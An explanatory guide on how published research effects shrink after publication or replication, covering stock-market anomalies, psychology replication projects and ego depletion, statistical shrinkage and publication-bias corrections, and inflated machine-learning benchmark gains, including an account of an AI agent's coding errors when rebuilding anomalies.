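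Alpha makes sense for testing a theory of markets, but it can mislead an investor because a portfolio of low-risk shares can have a positive alpha and a raw return near zero. Turning that alpha into profit requires further trades, such as borrowing to buy more of the low-risk shares. Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that may use similar techniques. An agent could mention this affiliation when citing the highest estimate.

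None of these rates measures what share of the published return remains. An anomaly can count as a success in all three studies because it earned a great deal before 2000, even if it has earned nothing since.

### Selection inflation or real change?

Chen and Zimmermann think that selection inflation is well below the 26% bound. They start from the t-statistic, an anomaly's average return divided by its standard error, and treat it as a true value plus random noise with a variance of 1. If the true values vary across anomalies with variance *σ*², the best estimate of a true value is:

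$$E(\theta \mid t) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\right)t$$

Luck alone would give the t-statistics a variance of about 1. Published anomalies have t-statistics large enough to put the estimate of *σ* at about 3, which implies a total variance of 10 before publication filters out weak results. A tenth of that is noise, so the formula shrinks the typical published return by 10%. More elaborate models by three research teams give 10% to 15%. If these estimates are right, selection inflation explains 10 to 15 of the 58 points of decay after publication, and most of the rest is real change.

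It is harder to show that academic papers caused the change. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) used a computer to generate 29,000 accounting ratios without any theory. They compared each published predictor with generated ratios that had performed well in the same original sample. After those samples ended, the published predictors retained 53% of their returns and the generated ratios retained 51%. If publication were the main cause, the published predictors should have decayed more. However, many of the generated ratios resemble published predictors, so investors who traded on the papers may have reduced the returns of both.

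One result in the same study points to a change in the market as a whole. The ratios that worked best from 1963 to 1980 showed no average decay from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 they earned only 40% of their original returns. If selection had inflated the original returns, the drop would have appeared right after 1980. Chen and colleagues mention two explanations others have proposed for the later fall: the rise of the internet and investors learning from academic papers.

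Recent work is also cautious about attributing the decline to crowding, in which too many investors follow the same strategy. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) notes that chance, or changes in volatility, trading costs or the reward for bearing risk, can produce the same decline. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compared strategies' simulated past returns with their live performance. Strategies launched after an unusually strong run for their type decayed more sharply, but crowding had no direct effect on average decay. The decay therefore looks more like a result of choosing flattering launch dates than of competition between traders. An agent can report with some confidence that returns fell after publication, but it should present trading on the paper as the likely cause of only some of the fall.

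### Where an average haircut fits badly

Investors often call a fixed percentage reduction a haircut. The 58% haircut would be too small for many investors today, according to Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?* They took about 200 published anomalies and calculated the median monthly return, in basis points, for two periods and two groups of US shares:

| Period | All shares | Largest companies (90% of market value) |
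|---|---:|---:|
| Through 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| 2006 onwards | 19 | 7 |

Using only the later period cuts the median by about 60%, and leaving out small companies instead cuts it by nearly half. Doing both leaves 15% of the original figure. The first reduction is mainly decay over time, while the second is a transfer loss for anyone who can't trade tiny companies. Even the 19 may be too favourable as an out-of-sample estimate, because the papers date from 1973 to 2016 and some of their original samples must run past 2005.

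Returns also varied by type of anomaly. Among the larger companies after 2005, the median profitability anomaly earned 24 basis points a month, the median momentum anomaly 5 and the median value anomaly −4. McLean and Pontiff's 58% reduction would leave the investor with 42 of the original 100 basis points, far more than the typical momentum variant has earned in these shares. Two seasonal variants of momentum earned about 50, so the agent would need to check which version its paper used. An investor who only buys shares would have done worse still. Across all the anomalies, the shares the strategies bought trailed the market by an average of 4 basis points a month.

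The better-performing types may also have done better by luck. Chen and Welch apply essentially the same shrinkage formula as Chen and Zimmermann, but to t-statistics for larger companies after 2005, which have a variance of only 1.09. The formula therefore keeps 8% of each return instead of 90%, and the best anomaly falls from 66 basis points to 6. Shrinking towards the average anomaly instead of zero would leave it at 13. The two papers are compatible, because an anomaly can be real in the original data and still have almost disappeared since.

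All these returns are before trading costs, which affect whether a strategy would break even. The 2020 draft of Chen and Velikov's *Zeroing in on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* put the average return after costs and decay at 8 basis points a month for 120 anomalies. The final version covered 204 anomalies and lowered the figure to 4 basis points, another case where an old draft would give the wrong number.

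Outside the United States, an agent may have no basis for assuming that a return pattern shrank after publication. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. They suggest that barriers to trading keep investors elsewhere from competing the profits away. But an agent can't infer that a US pattern is as strong in another country. *Replicating and Digesting Anomalies in the Chinese A-share Market* tested 469 anomaly variables, giving larger companies more weight, and found no significant return for about 83% of them.

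An agent may need to discount recent discoveries more than old ones. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) examined 72 anomalies using the Sharpe ratio, which divides return by volatility. Decay was 5 percentage points greater for each later year of publication, and publication year alone explained 30% of the differences in decay between anomalies. That trend can't continue indefinitely, so an agent shouldn't extend it linearly to a 2026 paper.

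A plausible theory is no reason to skip discounting a published return. Chen and colleagues found that predictors with a risk-based explanation did worse after their samples ended than other published predictors, although economists have argued that returns that compensate investors for risk should persist because publicity doesn't remove the risk. The 10% to 15% estimate of selection inflation applies only to patterns that rank shares against each other. For methods that forecast the whole market's return, Chen and Zimmermann found poor replicability and much weaker original evidence, though from only two large studies.

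### An agent rebuilds nine anomalies

An agent with access to price data could recalculate an anomaly itself instead of relying on averages. Vlad Rodeski's *Guardrails Make the Researcher*, published by Quantpedia, describes an exercise from July 2026 that shows how this can go wrong. Rodeski's team gave an agent nine papers on US shares, along with data from 1998 to 2025 that included companies no longer on the market. People chose the papers, test periods and cost assumptions. The agent read the papers, wrote and ran the code, and drafted the article.

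Several errors came from careless reading. One paper recommended buying shares that had fallen at least 50% relative to the market, but the agent worked from the abstract and built a strategy that bought recent winners. The agent also excluded shares priced below $5 instead of the paper's $0.50, which would have removed many of the companies the paper was about. The team now makes the agent quote each paper's own definitions before it writes any code. Two further checks compare the code with those definitions and the resulting trades with the paper's description.

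An agent that understands a strategy can still misjudge it by using the wrong data. In one exercise that ranked shares by price, $1 grew to about $500 using prices adjusted for later stock splits, but the same strategy lost nearly everything using the prices investors saw at the time. Companies tend to split their shares after a large rise, so a low adjusted price was a sign that a share would later do well.

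Three of the nine anomalies had significant returns over the full period, after adjustment for the market, but none had significant positive returns in 2023 to 2025. The study's only positive finding, a strategy with an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 1.95, came from a mistake by the agent. The published strategy considered only shares far below their highest price of the past year, and bought the recent losers among them and sold the recent winners short. The agent instead bought shares near their highs that had dipped, and sold short shares far from their highs that had jumped. When the team had the strategy rebuilt correctly, its market-adjusted return in 2023 to 2025 was negative. A similar mistake could also hide a real effect, so an agent's own recalculation needs checking before it supports a decay flag.

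The lack of survivors is weak evidence about the anomalies themselves, because the test lasted only 36 months. The average predictor in McLean and Pontiff's data had a t-statistic of 3.55 over 27 years. T-statistics grow with the square root of time, so an anomaly that kept its full strength would average only about 1.2 over three years and reach significance about one time in five. If the three stronger anomalies were typical and independent, there would be almost a 50% chance that none passed, even with no decay. These were also unusual years, in which a few very large companies drove the market up by about 23% a year.

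The exercise's test period began in 2023 for every paper, although the papers date from 2008 to 2025. For the oldest, the "in-sample" period includes 14 years after publication, when much of the decay may already have happened. The results therefore can't be used to calculate retained shares comparable to McLean and Pontiff's. The price effect in one of the nine papers was unstable according to the paper itself, so its failure isn't evidence of decay. Rodeski also builds trading-research agents and invites readers to submit strategies for testing, which gives him an interest in showing that the safeguards work. He acknowledges that a blind test, with replication outcomes hidden from the agent, would be harder.

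## Psychology: what replications show and how to shrink an unreplicated estimate

Unlike the investor, the manager can't download newer data, and most findings in psychology have never been replicated. An agent therefore needs to know how much of an effect usually remains when researchers repeat a study, and how to adjust an estimate from a study that nobody has repeated.

### Large replication projects

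The Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published a test of 100 psychology studies in 2015. According to *Examining reproducibility in psychology*, the group took articles that three leading journals had published in 2008 and repeated the key effect from each article's final study. They asked the original authors for materials and for comments on the plan. Fabry and Fischer (2015), in *Replication*, report that 97% of the original studies found a significant result, but only 36% of the replications did. The average correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.20, according to *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, so the retained share was 0.5. (A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things move together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one.)

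An agent may come across a different success rate for this project, 39%. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* gives this as the share of significant replications, but it is the share that the replication teams judged successful. The article also reports a correlation of 0.51 between original and replication effects, so studies with larger published effects still tended to have larger effects when retested.

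The Many Labs projects ran each experiment at dozens of sites, which shows whether an effect varies from place to place. In the first, published in 2014, 10 of 13 effects replicated. In Many Labs 2, published in 2018, 15 of 28 did, and the median *d* fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. The organisers picked the effects, so neither success rate can be generalised to psychology as a whole.

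SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, came closer to a representative sample. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The researchers drew candidate papers at random, but which ones were replicated also depended on feasibility. Most replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect as big as the original, but only 55% of claims replicated, or 49% when each paper counts once. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, a 58% drop when calculated from the unrounded values.

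The abstract of the SCORE paper also gives a reduction of 82% in shared variance, which is the square of the correlation, so the two percentages describe the same drop. An agent that reported an 82% loss of the effect would understate the retained share by more than half (0.18 instead of 0.42). The success rate also depends on how a successful replication is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 29% to 75%.

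| Project | Tested | Replicated | Original and later effect | Retained share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 studies | 36% | *r* 0.40, 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Many Labs 2 | 28 effects | 54% | *d* 0.60, 0.15 | 0.25 |
| SCORE, all fields | 164 papers | 49% | *r* 0.25, 0.10 | 0.42 |
| SCORE, psychology | 58 papers | 49% | *r* 0.29, 0.11 | 0.38 |

The first row compares means and the others compare medians. SCORE's average also combines two types of study whose correlations fell by different amounts. Where the replication team collected new data, the median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Where they used existing data, such as another survey, it fell only from 0.13 to 0.10. The manager's reminder trial would belong with the new-data studies.

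An average retained share can be a poor guide to a single study. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* covers 26 experiments with an overall retained share of 0.45. The 14 that replicated kept about 70% of their original effect, while the 12 that failed kept about 3%. Sorting studies by outcome exaggerates this gap, because a replication that came out low by chance counts as a failure. But if the true pattern is similar, an agent that multiplied every published effect by 0.45 would be wrong about most of them.

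An agent also can't rely on sample size to tell the two groups apart. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* pooled results from psychology's replication projects and found no correlation between an original study's sample size and whether it replicated. Larger original effects replicated more often, though the correlation was weak (0.21). One possible reason is that researchers use large samples when they expect small effects, so a large study isn't necessarily a strong test of its hypothesis.

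### Ego depletion

Experts sometimes disagree about what replications mean. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this ego depletion. Englert and Bertrams (2021) describe the usual experiment in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*. Half the participants start with a task that requires self-control and half with one that doesn't, and then everyone does a second task that requires it.

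Hundreds of studies supported the idea. A 2010 meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.62, according to Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*. Evan Carter and Michael McCullough raised the first serious challenge when they reanalyzed the same 198 comparisons and found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing. When they corrected for this, the effect disappeared and even turned slightly negative, according to *Cognitive Reserve?*.

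Hagger then led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. Mindset Online's *Roy Baumeister's willpower research was the most cited in psychology* reports that the replication's estimate was a *d* of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. That is a retained share of about 0.06. In *Developing an open science 'mindset'*, Hagger recalls seeking and getting support for the procedure from the theory's proponents before the study began.

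Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs later objected to the replication's first task. Participants pressed a key when a word on a screen contained the letter "e", but those in the depletion group had to hold back if the "e" was next to another vowel. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that participants in Baumeister's version first crossed out every "e" until it became a habit, which they then had to override. The replication left out the habit-forming stage, so perhaps its participants had little to resist.

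Vohs led a second test with more than 3,500 participants in 36 laboratories. Twenty laboratories used a version that restored the habit stage. The other 16 had people write without using certain letters and then answer questions such as how many seeds a watermelon contains. Englert and Bertrams call the overall result inconclusive, with a small effect on persistence in some analyses. They also argue that guessing well at questions like the watermelon one doesn't measure self-control. But experts on ego depletion had helped choose these tasks, and the theory would be very hard to test if its supporters rejected the task after every null result.

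*Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested the complaint that the tasks were too weak by running another multi-laboratory study with a more demanding first task. It found effects between 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no variation beyond chance. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review by Baumeister and other defenders, had already called the effect's replicability well established.

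Citations of the original ego-depletion claim were still rising after the failed replications, according to *Is Ego-Depletion Resistant to Replication Failures?*, a post from around 2022 on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog, Replication Index. Schimmack collected 1,818 test results from 166 articles on the subject. About 69% were significant, but their distribution suggested that only about 13% would have been without selection. The estimate is uncertain, and not all the tests were of main hypotheses, but an agent that counted favourable papers would be badly misled.

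An agent can add a decay flag without settling this dispute. The effect is close to zero if the critics are right, but if Dang and colleagues are right, a demanding task produces about half of the 0.62 and a mild one may produce almost nothing. The agent should tell a manager scheduling breaks between difficult tasks about both possibilities, because the higher estimate might apply to a long, exhausting shift.

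### Shrinking one published estimate

Most published effects have no such record of replications. Suppose the only study of an intervention reports a *d* of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20. The estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so it is significant. To adjust it, an agent could assume, for example, that true effects across similar studies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation *τ* of 0.20. About two-thirds of true effects would then lie between −0.20 and 0.20.

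The adjusted estimate is the published effect *b* multiplied by a fraction that depends on *τ* and the standard error *s*:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,b = \frac{0.04}{0.04+0.04}\times 0.50 = 0.25$$

Chen and Zimmermann applied this same calculation to stock returns, but here it uses units of effect size. The published estimate shrinks by half in this example because true effects and chance errors vary equally. If the standard error were 0.10, the fraction kept would be 0.8 and the estimate would fall only to 0.40.

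The remaining uncertainty about the true effect has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 s^2}{\tau^2+s^2}} = 0.14$$

The adjusted estimate is therefore 1.77 standard deviations above zero, which gives a probability of about 96% that the true effect is positive. The 95% range runs from about −0.03 to 0.53, so the published 0.50 could still be right.

If someone repeats the study with the same number of participants, the new result should be around 0.25. Its standard deviation is √(0.14² + 0.20²), or 0.245, which combines uncertainty about the true effect (0.14) with sampling error in the new study (0.20). To be significant in the same direction, the result must exceed 1.96 × 0.20, or 0.39, and the probability of that is about 28%. Someone who took the published 0.50 at face value would put the probability at about 71%.

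All these answers depend on the assumed spread:

| Assumed spread of true effects | Adjusted estimate | Direction right | Identical replication significant | Share of all such studies significant |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 87% | 9% | 8% |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 96% | 28% | 17% |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 98% | 43% | 28% |
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 99% | 56% | 47% |

The last column gives the percentage of studies with this standard error that would be significant, in either direction, if every result were published.

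Replication data can help the agent choose a row. In a normal distribution centred on zero, half of all effects are within 0.67 standard deviations of zero, so dividing the median size by 0.67 gives a rough spread. The median *d* of 0.15 in Many Labs 2 gives a spread of 0.22. SCORE's median replication correlation for psychology is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.22, which gives a spread of 0.33. *Publication bias in psychology* reports a larger median *d*, 0.33, for experiments that researchers had replicated many times, which gives a spread of 0.49. The spreads differ partly because researchers chose different effects to repeat. An agent should therefore show the adjusted estimate for at least two spreads instead of giving 0.25 as if it were a measurement.

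The mean of zero is also an assumption, namely that an untested intervention is as likely to help as to harm. If similar interventions had a true average effect of 0.15, the adjusted estimate in the example would be 0.33. But the agent would need unbiased trials to justify that average, because averaging published effects would reintroduce the inflation.

The calculation doesn't need a second discount for the significance filter, provided that the assumed spread covers both published and unpublished studies. Studies that estimated 0.50 either all pass the filter or all fail it, so the filter doesn't change how large their true effects are likely to be. The calculation doesn't correct for p-hacking, however. If the researchers tried ten analyses and reported the one that gave 0.50, the estimate is too high for a reason that the standard error doesn't capture, and the adjusted figure will be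 too high as well.

### What 180,000 studies imply about direction

An agent could also estimate the spread from a large collection of results. In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) built BEAR (Benchmarks of Empirical Accuracy in Research), an open database for this purpose. They analysed 16 of its datasets, with about 180,000 studies from medicine, economics, psychology, education and other fields.

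They first divided each estimate by its standard error to get a z-value. As in Chen and Zimmermann's model, this is a true value, here called the signal-to-noise ratio, plus random noise with a variance of 1. If every result were published, they could estimate how signal-to-noise ratios vary by fitting a curve to the z-values and removing the noise. Because many non-significant results are missing, they also estimated how much less likely those results were to appear:

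$$\omega = \frac{\Pr(\text{published}\mid |z|<1.96)}{\Pr(\text{published}\mid |z|\geq 1.96)}$$

An *ω* of 1 means no filter. For the original claims in SCORE, *ω* was 0.12, so non-significant results were about an eighth as likely to appear as significant ones. Some of this difference comes from SCORE's rule of choosing positive claims. The model then fills in the missing results and combines four normal distributions centred on zero to describe the full set. Subtracting 1 from each distribution's variance gives the distribution of signal-to-noise ratios.

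With this correction, between 28% and 52% of results would be significant, depending on the dataset. A result just at the threshold had a 30% to 44% chance of being significant in the same direction in an identical replication, and an 81% to 97% chance of having the right direction. (The paper's text gives 85% as the lower end, but its table has 81% for a collection of psychology meta-analyses.) Across all significant results, the direction was right at least 96% of the time.

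Van Zwet and colleagues conclude that a low replication rate doesn't show that most findings in a field are false. If a study of a real effect has a 20% chance of reaching significance and does reach it, an identical repeat will still fail four times out of five. They argue that effects are rarely exactly zero and aren't always large enough to detect reliably. Because nobody knows an effect's true size in advance, researchers can't design every study of a real effect to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.

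The SCORE replications suggest that this picture is too favourable for ordinary published work. The model predicts that 73% of identical replications of significant SCORE claims would succeed. The actual replications typically had larger samples, which should have raised the rate, but only 55% of claims replicated. Of the 175 claims with a significant replication result, 24 (about one in seven) had a pattern opposite to the original. The model doesn't include changes in setting, which could explain some of these reversals, or p-hacking, which could have inflated the original estimates. Van Zwet and colleagues exclude studies that readers have good reason to distrust, and their clearest predictions are for new, preregistered studies, in which researchers record their plans before seeing the data.

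This affects which row of the shrinkage table an agent should use. In the row with a spread of 0.20, only 17% of studies would be significant without a filter, fewer than in any of the 16 datasets. Matching the datasets would take a spread of about 0.3 to 0.6, which would leave 70% to 90% of the published effect. But in the replication projects, only 25% to 50% of the published effect remained. A spread of 0.20 gives a more realistic answer for a typical older psychology study, because its stronger shrinkage partly makes up for biases that the formula leaves out. A wider spread may suit a preregistered trial.

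The results also suggest that a decay flag should treat direction and size separately. "This finding may be false" would be the wrong warning for most significant results. For the reminder study, the agent could write, "The reminders probably help, but by less than the published 8 points, and a repeat of the same size might not find a significant effect." If a small replication has already failed, the agent shouldn't call it evidence of no effect, since small replications often fail even when the effect is real. Knowing only that the reminders help may still be of little use to the manager, because the gain could be as small as half a point.

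### Why a meta-analysis can keep the inflation

Pooling studies doesn't remove the inflation caused by selective publication. In the earlier example with 33 people per group, significant estimates averaged about 0.6, three times the true effect. If journals publish only significant results, a meta-analysis of 20 such studies will also give about 0.6, with a standard error of roughly 0.06. With an assumed spread of 0.20, the formula above would reduce this only to about 0.56, because it shrinks precise estimates less.

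Meta-analyses often report larger effects than careful tests of the same question. In education, meta-analyses report an average effect of 0.40, but large preregistered trials with guaranteed publication found 0.06, according to *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research*. The two sets of studies covered different interventions, so bias doesn't explain the whole gap. In psychology, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared meta-analyses of 15 effects with multi-laboratory replications of the same effects, and the meta-analytic estimates were about three times as large.

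Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022, *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*) doubt that publication bias can explain the whole difference. They reanalysed 13 of the meta-analyses under a worst-case assumption, discarding every significant result in the expected direction. The average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in 62% of cases the adjusted estimate was still larger than the replication estimate. Multi-laboratory studies also use the same materials at every site, which may weaken an effect. In one project on prejudice, 34 of 35 sites asked participants to imagine meeting a Muslim, although attitudes to Muslims probably varied across the nine countries. An effect weakened in this way would be an example of transfer loss, and the meta-analysis might then be closer to the truth for a well-adapted programme.

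Research on AI in education is a recent example of severe publication bias. In the PsyArXiv preprint *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) combined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses, most of which had reported benefits. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated an average effect of 0.196 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.323), about a third of the uncorrected figure. The effect in a comparable new study could be anywhere from −1.52 to 1.91, which includes both serious harm and enormous benefit, so a school can learn very little from the average, corrected or not.

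One of the best-known meta-analyses in this field covered 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance, with an effect size of 0.867. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* found no evidence of a benefit after correction. The meta-analysis received almost 400,000 visits within a month, according to a report republished by the National Education Policy Center (NEPC), a US research centre. The journal later retracted it over discrepancies in its analysis. NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* says hundreds of papers had cited it by then. The meta-analysis also had a problem that correcting for missing studies cannot fix. A review by Alyssa Lawson and colleagues, described in the same NEPC article, found that many of the underlying studies had compared ChatGPT users with students who received different teaching.

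The bias is stronger in some fields than in others. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning, found weak evidence against publication bias and a corrected effect of 0.50, with a wide interval from 0.00 to 0.72. An agent that cut every estimate in this field by two-thirds would give the mathematics teacher 0.17, which these data don't support as the best guess.

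### Corrections that disagree

Researchers have developed several ways to correct a meta-analysis, and each makes a different guess about the missing studies:

| Correction | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trim and fill | Adds mirror images of extreme results to replace studies that seem to be missing | Tends to correct too little |
| PET-PEESE | Extrapolates from small and large studies to one with no random error | Can mistake a real difference between small and large studies for bias |
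| Selection model | Estimates how often non-significant results go missing and gives more weight to those that remain | Has to assume how the filter works and how true effects vary |
| P-curve and p-uniform | Use only the significant results | Ignore the other results, and can mislead when true effects vary |
| RoBMA | Averages selection models and PET-PEESE, with more weight on models that fit the data better | By default, starts with a 50% probability that the average effect is exactly zero |
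| Worst case | Pools only results that are non-significant or in the unexpected direction | Gives a deliberately pessimistic limit, not a best estimate |

PET-PEESE starts from a regression of each study's effect on its standard error:

$$d_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,se_i + e_i$$

If small studies are published only when their effects are large, *β*₁ will be positive. The intercept *β*₀ estimates the effect that a study with a standard error of zero would find. If *β*₀ differs significantly from zero, researchers run a second regression that replaces the standard error with its square.

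These corrections can give estimates with opposite signs. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers* combined nine experiments on whether religious reminders make people more generous. The uncorrected effect was 0.21. Trim and fill reduced it to 0.09, while the PET regression gave −0.45, which would mean that the reminders make people considerably less generous. The most likely explanation is that the regression extrapolated badly from nine very different studies.

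Even in larger collections, the estimated effect of publication bias depends on the correction method. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)* reports that an earlier analysis of 433 psychology meta-analyses found only a small average drop in effect size after correction. Bartoš and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data with RoBMA in *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* and concluded that more than half of the meta-analyses notably overestimated the effect size.

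RoBMA may correct too much. In Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, Schimmack simulated studies whose true effects averaged 0.20 but varied widely, and kept only those with positive results. RoBMA's average estimate was 0.065, and in 31% of the simulations it gave moderate evidence that the average effect was exactly zero. Selection models alone also gave about 0.06, while PET-PEESE gave 0.42. PET-PEESE's estimate was close to the average true effect among the studies Schimmack kept, whereas selection models are meant to estimate the average across all the studies, including those he discarded.

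Schimmack chose a filter that suits the argument, since real journals select for significance as well as direction. But the criticism matters for the AI-in-education estimate, which also averages across models. Its lower limit of exactly 0.000 probably comes from models that fix the average effect at zero, and these pull the combined estimate down. Bartoš helped develop RoBMA, so an independent comparison of the methods would be more convincing. Few exist because, according to *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), researchers usually test a new correction in the paper that introduces it, on simulated data that overlap little with anyone else's.

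An agent should therefore use a large preregistered replication when it finds one, and treat corrected meta-analyses as the next-best evidence. For ego depletion, the corrected estimate pointed towards zero three years before the first multi-laboratory result did, but Lewis and colleagues' comparison shows that corrected estimates and replications often differ. If only a meta-analysis addresses the manager's question, the agent can report the uncorrected average with the results of at least two corrections, and state the assumption on which the corrections differ. Always choosing the lowest figure, though simpler, would steer some managers away from programmes that work.

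## Machine learning: reported gains that shrink on retesting

The engineer's paper reports that a new training method adds 3 points on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Those 3 points are the difference between the new method's score and the score of a baseline, the existing method used for comparison. In the manager's case, the comparison group was staff who got no reminders, but machine-learning researchers have to build their own comparison. A badly built one makes almost any new method look good.

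### Why gains fade

One problem is a weak baseline. Before training a model, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. If they tune these for their own method but not for the baseline they compare it with, they overstate the gain. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes two audits that found understated baselines. One team rechecked seven papers that claimed to improve models' reasoning through reinforcement learning (training by reward) and found that they had understated the starting models' scores. Another found underreported baselines in 60 of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods.

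A second problem is luck. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will beat the average run by about 1.5 points, even if the method does nothing. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of systems that learn to detect faked medical images, one configuration scored 87.0, against about 79.5 for a control that did no learning. Two more runs of the same configuration scored 76.5 and 74.5, which brought its average down to 79.3, about the same as the control. The study relies instead on a configuration that averaged 84.0, but over only two runs, which were 5 points apart.

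Tuning on the test set inflates scores in the same way. Suppose an engineer tries 20 equally good prompts on 1,000 questions, and for any two prompts, one is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the questions. The highest-scoring prompt will beat the average by about 1.3 percentage points by chance. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse.

Leakage occurs when the training data contain the test questions. Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, and many benchmarks are online with their answers. Leakage inflates scores, but it inflates the gain only if it helps the new method more than the baseline. If both methods start from the same leaky model, their scores may be too high by similar amounts. If the new method adds training data that happen to include the test, the entire 3-point gain could be memorisation.

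Choosing the best seed and tuning on the test set are clear cases of selection inflation. Weak baselines and leakage are flaws in the comparison, but the engineer can treat them the same way, because the gain was never as large as the paper reported. They also add to selection inflation, since a comparison that shows a larger gain is easier to publish.

A technique's effect really shrinks when newer models no longer need it. For example, a trick that makes a model check its arithmetic helps little once models do so anyway. This is one form of baseline drift, in which the comparison method performs better by itself over time. An engineer who still runs the old model should still get the original gain, because that model hasn't changed.

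### Early re-evaluations

Metric learning trains a model to place similar items close together, which is useful for image search. By 2020, many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the old method's low scores to a 2016 paper that had implemented it poorly. Later authors copied those scores instead of rerunning the method. One widely cited paper also used a stronger starting network than its competitors. Most papers had no separate validation data, so they tuned on the test set.

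Musgrave and colleagues retested 14 methods with the same network, tuned each one without looking at the test set, and averaged ten runs. On bird photographs, the 2006 method's top match was correct 68.1% of the time, more often than any other method's. The best newer method beat it by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 on products, far less than a doubling.

Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, had a similar problem. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) identified 26 papers proposing neural methods, but could reproduce the set-up of only 12. Simpler methods, once tuned, beat 11 of those 12. The neural methods mostly kept their published settings, which seems fair because the retest used the original datasets. The researchers couldn't test the other 14 papers, so an agent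 shouldn't count them as failures.

The field's main conference responded with a reproducibility track in 2020. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reviewed the track's 51 papers up to 2025 and found that the track had broadened to include new datasets, software and surveys. An agent therefore has to read a paper from this track before counting it as a retest.

The best-known retest of image recognition gave a more encouraging result. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedure. They divided the change in average error *L* between the old test set *S* and the new one *S′* into three parts:

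$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

*D* and *D′* are the wider pools of images that the two sets represent. The first part is the adaptivity gap, which arises when researchers tune models to the old test set, and it corresponds to selection inflation. The second is the difference between the two pools, a kind of transfer loss. The third is chance variation, which was too small to matter with 10,000 images.

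Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images, but the ranking of the models barely changed. ResNet-152 dropped from 78.3% to 67.0% and the older VGG-19 from 74.2% to 61.9%, so ResNet's lead grew from 4.1 points to 5.1, a retained share of 1.24. The newest models tended to lose slightly less than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning on the old test set had caused the drop. Very small leads were less reliable. One top model had led another by 0.4 points, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

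Part of the drop came from a bias in how the new images were matched to the old ones. The two sets were supposed to match on how readily people recognised each image as an example of its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, remeasured this and corrected the bias, which left only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. An agent that had found only the first retest would have overstated how badly the models generalised, and would have been wrong to discount one model's gain over another at all.

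### A 3-point gain against a tuned baseline

A recent retest happens to include a gain the same size as the engineer's. LoRA is an efficient way to adapt a language model by training a pair of small matrices for each layer and leaving the original weights unchanged. Researchers have published dozens of variants that reportedly outperform it. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 papers on these variants and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. It then compared plain LoRA with nine variants across many learning rates.

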